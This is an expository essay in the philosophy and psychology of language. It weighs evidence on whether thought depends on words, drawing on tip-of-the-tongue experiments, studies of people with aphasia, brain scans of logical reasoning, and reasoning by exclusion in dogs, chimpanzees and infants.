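*Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* (Calabi, 2016) quotes the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a person searching for a word is aware of a definite content and lacks only the word's sound. A supporter of the thought-first view could argue that since the speaker has the thought without the word, the thought can't consist of the word and must have come first.

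The argument does refute one version of the claim that people think in words. If having a sextant in mind were only silently hearing the sound "sextant", nobody could search for that word without hearing it. But the Italian students were clearly searching for particular nouns, and many could recall nothing about how those nouns sounded.

But someone who is missing one word may still be thinking in others. Most of these experiments give people the meaning as a definition, so a student looking for "sextant" can silently repeat "instrument for measuring angles at sea". Faces are better in this respect, because a passenger can recognise the actor on the plane without anyone describing him, though the passenger could still have been thinking "the man from *The Godfather*".

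Ball tried to remove this help. In one experiment, people learned pairs of words, then saw one word of a pair and tried to recall the other, so the cue gave no hint of the missing word's meaning. When they failed, they had to choose a related word from four options. People with the tip-of-the-tongue feeling were no better at choosing a word related in meaning than people who had simply forgotten. In a similar experiment, they were better at choosing one related in sound. People searching for a word in daily life usually know what they want to talk about, but these participants did not. Still, the result shows that the feeling alone doesn't prove that a person has the meaning in mind.

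The evidence about gender also counts against the argument. The gender of "pietra" is a fact about Italian, not about stones. A student who knows the gender but can't recall the whole word has already retrieved part of it, so this is not a case of thought without language. Someone who believes that we think in a public language could say that we think in its words without their sounds, much as Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggested for Hurlburt's reports. The tip-of-the-tongue state would then be when we notice that the sounds are missing.

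A concept also differs from a proposition. "Sextant" can't be true or false, and, as we would expect from the context principle, it affects what someone asserts only as part of something larger. A person stuck on the word may have the rest of the sentence ready, as in "Sailors used to navigate with a ...", in which case most of the proposition is already in English.

Finally, everyone in these experiments could speak, so the results don't test Davidson's claim that only an interpreter of speech can think. For that, we would need to study creatures that have no language. To test whether reasoning depends on grammar, we would need to study people who have lost their grammar as well as the sounds of their words, as some people with aphasia have.

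### What does the phrase report?

In the second part of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues that someone who says "It's on the tip of my tongue" is telling us that the right word has escaped them and that they hope to find it soon, not describing an experience. Various feelings may go with the remark, but they are not what it means. He thinks James made the situation sound mysterious, as if the word were present and absent at once, because James took the remark for a report of an inner experience. Wittgenstein suggests imagining people who said a word was on the tip of their tongue but never found one. We would have little reason to think they meant what we mean by the phrase.

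If Wittgenstein is right, saying "It's on the tip of my tongue" isn't evidence of a hidden thought. A person who says it and then produces "sextant" has shown an ability, as has someone who says "Now I can go on" and then continues a series of numbers. A thought may still have come first, but the evidence for it has to come from what people can do.

Ariso (2020), in *Confusing Subjective with Objective Criteria of Correctness*, applies this approach to the moment when the word comes to mind. People feel a kind of click, as if the word fitted a mould that was already there. Ariso objects that the click can't prove that anything fits, because the person can't tell a correct click from one that merely seems right. On this view, the click is no evidence that the person already had a meaning in mind that called for exactly this word. It is closer to an aesthetic reaction, like finding that a picture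 now hangs straight.

This is a fair warning about introspection, but the Italian experiments do not rely on introspection alone. The students wrote down the word's gender before they heard the word, and then said whether it was the one they had been looking for. When they said yes, their earlier answer was right 84% of the time. When they said no, it was at chance. If they had said yes only because the word's gender matched their guess, they would also have rejected words whose gender did not match, and their guesses about rejected words would have been wrong more than half the time. The students therefore seem to have said yes based on information they already had, though it was partly information about an Italian noun.

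Calabi concludes that the tip-of-the-tongue state can be several kinds of experience. Sometimes it is the belief that one knows a certain name, and sometimes it is a bodily feeling, such as a sense of effort. Calabi compares the experience of knowing part of a word's sound to perception. Someone who knows that an author's name begins with T and rhymes with "rain" is like someone who sees a shape move behind a curtain but can't yet tell what it is.

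This variety weakens Goldman's inference that the experience has a wordless content. When the state is a belief, the person believes "I know that name", which is a thought about a word. When it resembles perception, the person partly perceives a word. Only some cases, such as the actor on the plane, involve a clear idea of the thing itself, and even then that idea might not be what makes the state feel as it does. Calabi is unsure whether these experiences support either side in the debate over whether thinking has a feel of its own.

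### How much of a sentence is ready before we speak?

Whole sentences make a better test because they express something true or false. Suppose a speaker sees a drawing of bees stinging a man. She can say "Bees are stinging a man" or "A man is being stung by bees", and a Japanese speaker would put the verb last. All of these sentences seem to express the same idea. That idea has to include who is doing the stinging, but it doesn't have to put either the bees or the man first.

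The psychologists Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock recorded where people looked while they described drawings like this. People can recognise what a simple drawing shows within a few tenths of a second, without moving their eyes. But a speaker looks at the man for about a second before saying "A man", and then at the bees for about a second while saying "is being stung by". The harder something is to name, the longer people look at it. Speakers seem to grasp the event first and then find the words one at a time, often while they are already talking. Similarly, naming a picture of a single object can take more than 900 milliseconds, of which recognising the object typically takes less than 150.

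This is stronger evidence than any tip-of-the-tongue state that a thought can come before its words. Someone who has grasped that bees are stinging a man has apparently grasped a whole proposition, and a few tenths of a second is too short to put it silently into a sentence. One could object that recognising a scene is only perception, not yet judgement, but the speaker who begins with "A man is being stung" has at least used what she saw to choose a passive sentence.

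However, the drawing gives speakers the whole content at once, whereas in conversation they have to come up with it themselves. Like the people who answered sums in a hurry, they may still be working it out as they talk. Hesitations such as "um" occur about once in every 20 words of spontaneous speech, and most researchers think that people rarely, if ever, plan an entire utterance before they begin. Levelt (1992), in *Accessing words in speech production*, uses as a motto a remark by the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, who believed that many great speakers did not yet know what they would say when they opened their mouths.

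Some slips do show that speakers choose words ahead of time. A person who says "I'm not in the read for mooding" must have chosen the word "read" before reaching the place where it belonged. Evidence that a speaker has planned the end of a sentence is evidence of a wordless thought only if we can also show that the words were not yet there, as the timing of the drawings suggests.

### "That isn't what I meant"

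The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that we do not think in English, citing the experience of writing a sentence and then realizing it isn't what we meant. Suppose Maya's brother loses the keys and she writes to him, "I don't mind that you lost them." She deletes that, tries "I forgive you", which is too solemn, and settles on "I was annoyed, but it doesn't matter." If her first sentence wasn't what she meant, then she had a meaning in mind that was distinct from that sentence.

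This argument is stronger than the one based on a missing word. Maya had all the words, grammar and sounds of her first sentence and still judged it wrong. She rejected a complete proposition, so whatever she compared it with must have had enough content to conflict with it.

Perhaps she compared it with another sentence. Someone who says "mushroom" and corrects it to "mustache" had probably already chosen the right word, so they are comparing one word with another. Maya's case looks different, because she rejected two sentences before she had a better one. But she might have silently said something else in the meantime, such as "That was so careless". Or, if English had failed her, she might have been trying to translate an expression from another language.

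She may also have had nothing in mind beforehand for the sentence to match. Reading "I don't mind", she may have noticed that it commits her to not having been annoyed, and found that she could not agree. For this she needs a belief or a feeling about what happened, but not a finished message. Wittgenstein makes a related point in section 335 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He says that we like to describe the search for the right expression as translating a thought that is already there, and that this picture fits some cases better than others. Sometimes a person gives in to a mood and the words come, or makes a gesture and then looks for words to match it. He then asks what the thought consisted in before it was expressed, and leaves the question open.

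Maya's deletions show at most that something with content, other than the sentences she rejected, guided her choice. It had to rule out "I don't mind" and "I forgive you", but it need not have picked out "I was annoyed, but it doesn't matter" in advance. Her attitude may have been vague until the word "annoyed" made it definite, in which case part of the thought came with the sentence.

Ariso's warning therefore applies more strongly to Maya than to the Italian nouns. She feels that her last sentence is what she meant all along, but there is no earlier record of her meaning, as there was of the gender the students wrote down. Other evidence could replace such a record. If she had slammed a door when she heard about the keys, we could be fairly sure that she was annoyed before she wrote anything, but the sentence she deleted would add little to that evidence.

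## Can adults still reason after losing their language?

Someone who can't recall a word can still think in the rest of their language, but some people with severe aphasia can't put a sentence together or tell from a sentence they hear who did what to whom. If adults think in a public language such as English, these people should also have trouble thinking about anything complicated. Some do reason badly, but others solve problems as well as anyone else. Researchers disagree about how much a few such cases can prove.

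### Sums without sentences

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe trouble with grammar. In one test, the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. They scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

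Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. On 40 subtractions made up of such pairs, the men scored 40, 35 and 37. They also solved most problems with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where you have to treat "3 × 2" as a unit, much as a listener has to treat "who killed the lion" as a unit in "The man who killed the lion was angry". The men solved between 43 and 52 of 64 such problems, and only seven of their mistakes came from ignoring the brackets and working left to right. If solving these problems required English grammar, the men should have failed.

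They don't seem to have calculated in number words either. When S.O. had to label a group of counters, he said the correct word 62% of the time and wrote it 14% of the time, but he always wrote the correct digit. But the men still had some language. S.A., for example, matched 60 of 66 spoken words with the right picture.

Arithmetic may not be typical of thinking, because people practise it for years with written symbols. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, argue that language supports reasoning, but they also discuss cases that seem to count against this view. The psychologist Ian Apperly and colleagues tested a patient with severely impaired grammar who could still work out what someone mistakenly believed, and even what one person mistakenly thought another believed. Another team gave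 five people with aphasia the landmark task that Carruthers explains by silent sentences, and concluded that language probably helped but was not critical.

Some people with severe aphasia can also reason about how things work. *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2025) mentions two who could find the part that made a Rube Goldberg machine fail. Such a machine does a simple task through a long chain of steps. For example, a ball rolls into a cup, and the cup's weight pulls a string.

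### Finding a person's language areas

Patients like these show what people can do with very little language, but not how people normally do it. Someone who loses their language might learn to solve problems in a new way. Researchers therefore also study healthy adults with functional MRI, a brain scan that measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity.

Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses such scans to study the language network, the brain areas that respond when a person understands or produces language in any form. These areas vary in position from person to person and lie close to areas with other functions, so her laboratory first locates them in each individual. People in the scanner read sentences, one word at a time, and lists of pronounceable nonwords. In each of five regions on the left side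 of the brain, the researchers select the 10% of tissue whose response to sentences most exceeds its response to nonwords. They then check whether the same tissue responds when that person does something else.

The physics study used this method with about 40 adults. They watched videos of an unstable tower of yellow and blue blocks, standing on a floor that was half red and half green. Sometimes they judged which half of the floor more blocks would land on if the tower fell, and sometimes whether the tower contained more yellow or more blue blocks. The two judgements were equally difficult. Predicting the fall produced a stronger response than comparing the colours in several areas towards the front and top of the brain, but these areas did not overlap with the language network.

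In 2024, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson drew on research of this kind to argue in *Nature* that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. According to *Scientific American*, Fedorenko holds that people can solve new problems and reason about one another without words.

Fedorenko still held this view in November 2026. In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), she says there is strong evidence that we don't think in language, and calls the probabilistic language of thought the field's best current guess about how we do much of our reasoning. She also thinks the brain has separate mechanisms for reasoning about the physical world, other people's minds and abstract relations. She says people with severe aphasia have lost the ability to translate between thoughts and language, but many can still do mathematics, find their way around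 and solve sudoku puzzles.

Fedorenko adds that inner speech can't be essential to complex thought, because a fair number of people say they never experience it. This is weaker evidence than the scans, since a person who never hears an inner voice might still think in words without being aware of them. Hurlburt's reports of unsymbolized thinking don't rule out that possibility either.

### Rules, syllogisms and patterns

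Logic is a harder case for Fedorenko's view than reasoning about falling towers, because whether a conclusion follows depends on how the premises are combined, and grammar also combines parts into wholes. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned 29 healthy adults, at least 17 of whom did each task. The tasks tested induction (working out a general rule from examples) and deduction (drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true).

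To test induction, the researchers asked people to discover how a hidden rule changed lists of numbers. For example, people might see that it turned 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and then have to say what it would do to 8, 6, 3. The rule was to write the list backwards and then carry on forwards from the second number, which gives 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. A natural guess from the first list is that the rule copies the last number to the front, but that would give 3, 8, 6, 3. After each attempt, people found out whether they were right and tried again with a new list. After eight lists, the researchers revealed the rule and asked people to apply it to two more. Comparing the two stages allowed the researchers to separate discovering a rule from using it.

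In the deduction task, people read short arguments, called syllogisms, and judged whether the conclusion followed. For example, the first premise might be that if a block is large, it is not yellow. In an easy problem, the second premise was that the block was large, and people judged whether it followed that the block was not yellow. In a hard problem, the second premise was that the block was yellow, and people judged whether it followed that the block was not large. The sentences were about equally complicated in both, but the hard inference requires more thought. Half of the problems used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag".

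The third task used patterns instead of numbers or sentences. People looked at four geometric images and chose the one that did not belong. In the easy version, three images showed the same simple shape, so people could spot the odd one at a glance. In the hard version, they had to work out what three of the images had in common. Such puzzles, which psychologists call matrix reasoning, involve both induction and deduction, because people guess at a rule and then use it to eliminate options.

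Reading sentences raised the signal in the language network by about 1.55% more than reading nonwords did. Discovering a rule raised it by only 0.26% more than applying one. This difference was statistically reliable, so the network may play some minor part in induction, but it responded no more strongly when people were working out a rule than when they read nonwords. The response was 0.15% stronger for the hard patterns than for the easy ones, and 0.04% weaker for the hard syllogisms than for the easy ones, but neither difference was reliable.

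The result for patterns is more convincing than the result for syllogisms. The language network hardly responded to the patterns, hard or easy. It responded strongly to both hard and easy syllogisms, about as much as to ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues think it only processed the wording of the premises and passed them on to another system for reasoning. That is plausible, because hard syllogisms took people longer and led to more mistakes but produced no more activity in the network. But comparing hard and easy problems can't reveal anything the network does equally in both. It might, for example, carry out the easier part of an inference that both share.

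The researchers also looked for areas that did respond to the extra reasoning. One candidate was the *multiple demand network*, a set of areas on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult task, such as keeping several locations in mind. It responded strongly when people discovered rules and solved hard patterns, but not much more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. The hard syllogisms produced a stronger response in a different set of areas, also towards the front and top of the brain. Since the scanner detected reasoning in these other areas, the weak responses in the language network were not due to a general failure to detect it.

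### Two men who could not follow a sentence

Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50. Both had extensive damage to the language areas and great difficulty telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". They did the task with number lists on paper, over several sessions. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither did reliably better or worse than 40 people of similar age without brain damage. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, the men could explain the rules with gestures or a sketch. This suggests they had understood the general rules and weren't just guessing the next answer.

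S.A. and G.S. also took a standard pattern test, in which they chose one of five images to complete an array. S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26. Only a few percent of people their age would do as well.

Hope Kean told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, that scans can reveal whether language areas take part in reasoning, while people with aphasia can help show whether reasoning *needs* those areas. Each method makes up for a weakness of the other. A brain area might respond during a task without being necessary for it. S.A. and G.S. might have found an unusual way to reason after their brain damage, but then we would expect healthy adults' language areas to respond strongly to the puzzles, and they did not.

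The evidence is weakest for pure deduction. The men could not do the syllogisms because they could not read them well enough, and the pattern tasks also involve induction. Kean and colleagues call for a purely deductive test without words. They also acknowledge that two people is a small sample, but people with such severe aphasia are rare, and people with milder aphasia might be reasoning with what remains of their language.

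### When reasoning suffers too

Studies of larger groups make language look more important. Baldo and colleagues compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. In one test, participants had to put pictures in order so that they told a story, for example about people cooking a meal. The group with aphasia earned 35% of the available points and the other group 61%. In another test, which required less reasoning, participants had to spot what was missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad, and the groups scored 49% and 69%. After allowing for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage, the researchers found a reliable difference only for ordering pictures.

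This doesn't establish that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. The two gaps, 26 and about 20 percentage points, are fairly similar. By the norms for their age, seven of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired at spotting missing parts, compared with five at ordering pictures.

The card-sorting results are harder to dismiss. In this test, people match cards by colour, shape or number, but the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" and sometimes changes the rule without warning. On average, 46 stroke patients with aphasia completed 2.6 of six possible rounds, and 35 without aphasia completed 4.4. The patients who understood language worst completed one round or none. *Inner Speech*, a review of research on silent speech, describes a related study of 107 stroke patients in which those with aphasia did worse on pattern puzzles, especially ones that required reasoning about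 relations and not just visual matching. S.A. and G.S. solved similar puzzles very well. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, people with global aphasia, which severely affects both speaking and understanding, also tend to have the most trouble with numbers.

Kean and colleagues reply that a single stroke can damage more than one brain area. If the language network lies next to areas that people need for reasoning, one stroke can damage both, and the two impairments will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other. Baldo and colleagues allowed for the size of the damage, but two strokes of the same size can affect different areas. They also accept that language and reasoning might depend on separate networks that overlap. One person who reasons well without language is therefore stronger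 evidence than many who have lost both, because no such person should exist if reasoning depended on language.

Baldo and colleagues doubt that anyone has found an adult who can still reason after losing language. They say that in most of the famous cases, which researchers describe as severe aphasia, people have lost grammar but still understand many words. They call aphasia severe only when people fail to match even simple words with pictures. None of their patients with aphasia that severe did well at card sorting, but many who had mainly lost grammar did.

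The objection probably applies to S.A. He appears to be the same S.A. as in the arithmetic study two decades earlier, since the age fits and the brain damage came from the same unusual infection. At the time of that earlier study, he understood most of the single words he heard. He may also have had some inner speech. In one study that Baldo and colleagues cite, 82% of people whose aphasia mainly affected speaking said they could hear the word they wanted in their head. By contrast, the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor recalled that her stroke left a dramatic silence in her head. She could still think in pictures but had difficulty reasoning through problems.

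The patients make it hard to believe that reasoning requires English grammar, although they don't show that people can reason without any words. Even Baldo and colleagues agree that grammar and reasoning seem to be independent. S.A. might have silently said "backwards" while working out a rule, but "backwards" does not specify which numbers to repeat. To state the whole rule, he would have had to combine several words in a definite way, and his English grammar was apparently too impaired for that. If he used words at all, he probably needed something else to put them together, such as an inner code or an image of the list.

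### Reasoning while talking

Researchers can also test whether words help by having healthy people say something irrelevant while they think, which avoids the problem of brain damage. According to Baldo and colleagues, people solve problems less well while repeating nonsense syllables or irrelevant words, and tapping a rhythm is much less disruptive. In one experiment, adults who repeated speech as they heard it did badly on a test of understanding someone else's false belief, but those who tapped did not.

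Kean and colleagues argue that many such experiments lack a proper control. Talking may be harder than tapping, in which case it would interfere with almost any task. Researchers need to check that the two distractions are equally hard on their own, then show that talking disrupts the reasoning task reliably more. They also need to show that the nonverbal distraction disrupts some task, since otherwise it may be too weak to serve as a comparison. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe took more care to match the two distractions and found that people judged false beliefs equally well under both.

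Kean and colleagues also point out that repeating syllables mainly engages brain areas for hearing and pronouncing speech, not the language network. This is a good reply to the view that we reason with word meanings or grammar, but a weaker one to Baldo and colleagues, who suggest that people silently repeat information to keep it in mind and direct their attention. Such rehearsal may well use the areas for hearing and pronouncing speech, so an experiment that disrupts those areas is a suitable test of their suggestion.

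If words help only in this way, they are an aid to reasoning, like notes on paper. Baldo and colleagues say that language supports reasoning but isn't indispensable. They also mention research in which talking through a problem helped European Americans but could hinder East Asian Americans. If some people reason better when they stop putting things into words, it's unlikely that everyone reasons in words.

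### Can language matter if other areas do the thinking?

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that abilities are not necessarily separate just because they use separate brain areas. They argue that grammar and pronunciation become specialised and occupy their own areas as people become skilled speakers, but language can still affect what other areas do. In one experiment, for example, hearing a word enabled people to see an object that had been invisible to them, even though seeing is not a linguistic process.

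One effect of losing language is difficulty focusing on a single feature. Cherries and bricks have little in common apart from their colour, and people with aphasia have trouble noticing similarities of this kind. Healthy people also find it harder to focus on one feature when a task interferes with their use of language. Perhaps silently saying "red" helps us ignore everything else about the cherry. That would also explain why people with aphasia do badly at card sorting, where they have to attend to colour and ignore shape and number.

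This evidence is open to Kean's objections about strokes and missing controls. A different sort of experiment, from Lupyan and colleagues, avoids both problems. People learn to sort unfamiliar things into categories more easily when the categories have names, even if their other experience is the same. Damage or distraction would not easily explain this result.

The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Lupyan and colleagues say Fedorenko holds that language is strictly for communication, but the 2024 article said only that communication is its *primary* function. Kean and colleagues, who include Fedorenko and Piantadosi, agree that the language network constantly interacts with other systems and that words may help by storing the intermediate results of our thinking, as digits and diagrams do. Lupyan and colleagues say that the influence of language on thought does not mean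 we think *in* language. The two sides differ mainly over how much words change what a person can think.

### Which claims does this evidence test?

These findings count most directly against the claim that adults think in sentences of a public language. S.A. and G.S. found complicated rules although they could barely use such sentences, and healthy adults solved similar problems with little involvement of their language network. Adults may still do some thinking in words. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that functional MRI could miss a brief contribution from the language network. The tests also concerned numbers, shapes and bare logical forms, and people might rely more on words when deciding whether to forgive a friend or how to vote.

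Frege thought that human beings need sentences to be conscious of a thought. G.S. was presumably conscious of the rules he sketched, and if so, he is a counterexample. But Frege's more general idea was that we need symbols that we can perceive, and he counted mathematical signs among them. The number tasks don't refute this idea, because digits are such signs and the patients handled them well. The patterns and the false-belief tests are better evidence against it, since those patients had no comparable notation.

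The evidence doesn't show whether people need language to *learn* to reason. S.A. and G.S. had spoken English for decades before their brain damage, so they may have needed language to learn the skills they kept after losing it. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics, and Kean and colleagues leave the same possibility open for logic.

This evidence also doesn't refute Davidson's claim that only an interpreter of speech can have thoughts. S.A. still understood many words when researchers tested his arithmetic, so he could interpret some of what people said to him. Even a person who had lost all language would refute Davidson only if he required a thinker to be able to interpret speech now, and only by solving a problem that clearly required beliefs. If it is enough to have interpreted speech in the past, no adult who has lost a language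 could refute him. A counterexample that worked on either reading would have to be a creature that had never understood a word.

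## Do animals, infants and people raised without a language have thoughts?

Researchers looking for thinkers who have never understood a word have studied animals, babies too young to speak, and deaf people who grew up without a sign language. Much of this work concerns the kind of inference Maya made when she ruled out the car and concluded that her keys were in the drawer. Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism, and psychologists often call it inference by exclusion. It is a useful test because "or" and "not" don't stand for anything a creature can see or smell, so an animal that reasoned this way would seem to have thoughts that combine the way sentences do. But a creature can often look in the right place without using either concept.

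### A dog at a crossroads

The standard example goes back to Chrysippus, a Greek philosopher of the third century BC. A hunting dog reaches a place where three roads meet, sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that its prey took one of the three roads, but neither of the first two. Aberdein recounts that John Preston of Queens' College argued at Cambridge in 1615 that dogs can use logic. Preston said that a hound has in mind that the hare went this way or that way, then "smells out the minor with his nose", where the minor is the premise that rules out one of the ways.

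Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, argues that we can explain the dog's behaviour equally well by probabilities attached to a mental map, a method some robots use. Suppose the dog starts by treating the three roads as equally likely, and its nose picks up the scent nine times out of ten on the right road and never on a wrong one. Once it has sniffed at two roads and smelled nothing, the probability of the third rises from 33% to 83%, which gives the dog good reason to run down it. This explanation requires a map and some way of registering how likely each road is, but no symbol for "or" or "not". It still credits the dog with representing places where its prey might be, so it doesn't support the view that dogs have no thoughts at all.

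Real dogs may not behave like the one in the story. *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) describes an experiment in which a researcher left a reward behind one of three screens. After finding nothing behind two screens, children aged four to six sped up on the way to the third, as if they knew the reward had to be there, but dogs slowed down, as if they were losing hope.

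### Half a grape

In a common test for animals, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows that one cup is empty. Apes, monkeys, ravens and parrots have all then chosen the other cup. But an animal could do this just by avoiding a cup it has seen to be empty, without concluding anything about the other one.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, found a way around this problem. An experimenter hid a grape under one of two cups, and the chimpanzee chose a cup without seeing what was under it. The experimenter then lifted the other cup and offered the chimpanzee a choice between the cup it had chosen and half a grape in plain view. If the lifted cup was empty, the whole grape was under the chimpanzee's cup, so the better choice was to keep it. If the grape was under the lifted cup, the chimpanzee's cup was empty,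 so the better choice was to take the half.

Nine chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo mostly chose sensibly. On average, they took the smaller piece in 71% of trials when the other cup had held the food, and in 13% when it had been empty. Six of the nine showed a reliable difference individually. The chimpanzees did not improve with practice, which suggests that they hadn't just learned a rule. An earlier version of the experiment, in which the half grape replaced the cup that the experimenter had removed, gave a clear result only in the first session.

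The chimpanzees evidently used information about one cup to decide about the other, so avoiding empty cups can't be the whole explanation. But Jones and Call acknowledge that a chimpanzee might only have changed its estimate of the chance that its own cup held a grape, which is the same kind of explanation Rescorla gives for the dog's behavior.

Another result is relevant to Davidson's claim that a believer must grasp that beliefs can be false. The chimpanzees gave up their choice for half a grape in 11% of trials when they had seen where the grape went, and in 53% when they had guessed. They were apparently less sure when they had guessed. Davidson could reply that being unsure where a grape is differs from thinking that one's own belief may be wrong, and the experiment does not rule out this reply.

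### What does a one-year-old infer?

Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, showed short films to 24 babies aged 12 months and 24 aged 19 months. In one film, an umbrella and a doll with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup scoops up one of them so that only its top shows, and a baby can't tell which it is. Then the screen drops and reveals the umbrella, so the cup must contain the doll. In half the films, the cup contained an umbrella instead. Babies looked longer at this impossible ending than at the expected one, for 10.5 seconds against 7.7 at 19 months, and for 7.6 against 6.2 at 12 months.

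Longer looking might only mean that babies noticed the wrong set of objects at the end, so the researchers also measured what babies did when they could first have worked out the answer. Their pupils widened more than in films where they had already seen which object went into the cup. They also shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup more often, in 71% of trials compared with 50%. Adults who watched similar films reacted in much the same way.

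In *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022) accept that babies infer what is in the cup but doubt that they use "or" or "not" to do so. A baby may remember an umbrella and a doll, and may see that the cup contains an object it has not yet identified. When the umbrella appears elsewhere, only the doll is unaccounted for, so the baby matches it to the object in the cup. The baby can do this without considering and rejecting the possibility that the cup contains the umbrella.

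This explanation does not work when there is one object and two places to look. In such experiments, Feiman and colleagues found that babies did not use the empty location as a clue at 15 months, began to do so at 17 months, and did so reliably at 20 months. Most children understand many words by that age.

Even if Feiman and colleagues are right about the films, the babies had a thought that went beyond what they could see. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* (Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás, 2020) found that infants who had worked out the identity of a hidden object in this way could then use that conclusion to learn which object a person preferred. One thing we expect of a belief is that it can be combined with other information.

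### Why do older children fail?

If one-year-olds can reason by exclusion, two-year-olds should find it easy. Mody and Carey gave children a harder test with two pairs of cups. An experimenter hid one sticker in each pair, then a second adult opened one cup and found it empty. The other cup in that pair had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair had an even chance of containing one.

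Children aged two and a half almost never picked the empty cup, but they chose the cup that was certain to hold a sticker only 36% of the time, about what we would expect if they ruled out the empty cup and picked at random from the other three. Three-year-olds chose the certain cup 58% of the time and five-year-olds 76%. The youngest children did better than chance in practice trials with three cups, where one cup obviously held a sticker, so they understood the game to some extent, although the four-cup version also required them to remember more.

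Mody and Carey suggest that the youngest children had "maybe here" and "maybe there" as two separate thoughts, so seeing an empty cup ruled out one without strengthening the other. Someone who understands "or" knows that if one option is wrong, the other must be right.

Children may also fail because they don't keep several possibilities in mind. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), three-year-olds saw one coin go into a single chest and another go into one of a pair. They chose the single chest, which was certain to hold a coin, only about 60% of the time. But when they had to throw one chest away and keep the rest, they threw away one of the pair almost 90% of the time. Both results make sense if most children guess which chest in the pair has the coin and treat the guess as a fact, because they would then think they know where both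 coins are and which chest is empty.

Other researchers think such tasks underestimate toddlers. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, asked 36 toddlers to pick one of two things, for example by pointing to the "dax" when they saw a ball and an unfamiliar object. Children already looking at the right object often glanced at the other before pointing, apparently to rule it out. They did this in 57% of trials when they had to work out the answer by elimination, and in 23% when they knew it directly. This difference is hard to explain if they were simply matching a new word to a new object. But Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2026), in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, repeated a four-container experiment in which two-year-olds had done well, and found that their success did not carry over to an easier three-container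 version.

Language does seem to help with these tasks. Grigoroglou, Hackeek and Ganea (2024), in *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, gave children practice before a nonverbal search task. Children aged two and a half succeeded if they had heard sentences like "there is no coin" about a cup, but not if they had only seen that the cup was empty. Reasoning without words can also help children understand language. *Logical thought and logical words* (2026) reports that three-year-olds understood "or" better just after solving an exclusion problem without words. When a sentence said that an object was one thing or another, they named one of those two things 89% of the time, against 75% for children who had not had to make an inference. This suggests that children don't have to learn the word "or" before they can reason this way.

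### Same and different

Comparing relations is a different sort of abstract thinking. Suppose a chimpanzee sees two identical cups and has to match them with either two identical padlocks or a shoe and a comb. The padlocks are the right answer because they are also identical to each other, even though they look nothing like cups. The American psychologist David Premack found that Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words, could solve such problems, but that chimpanzees without this training could not.

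Chimpanzees do not need training as elaborate as Sarah's to match relations. Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported in 1997 that chimpanzees could do this if they had learned to use one token for pairs of identical things and another for pairs of different things. A token may help by giving the chimpanzee an object to think of in place of a relation. The chimpanzee can then think of the token for each pair and check whether the tokens match, instead of comparing "these are the same" with "those are the same".

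Infant chimpanzees with no such training also seem to notice sameness. After handling a pair of identical objects, they were less interested in a new identical pair than in a pair of different objects, though they couldn't use the relation to choose an answer. Tokens therefore seem to make a relation easier to use, but they aren't always necessary. Two hooded crows that had practised matching cards by colour, shape and number later matched relations without tokens. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) argue in *Concept Learning in Animals* that animals have several kinds of concept once thought to be uniquely human. Where a symbol did help, it was a single token without grammar, which is far less than a language.

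### Can an ape tell that someone is mistaken?

Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded where they looked. In one film, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then leaves. The man comes back with a stick. Of the apes that looked at either haystack, about two thirds looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find the figure. In a similar film about a stolen stone, about three quarters did so.

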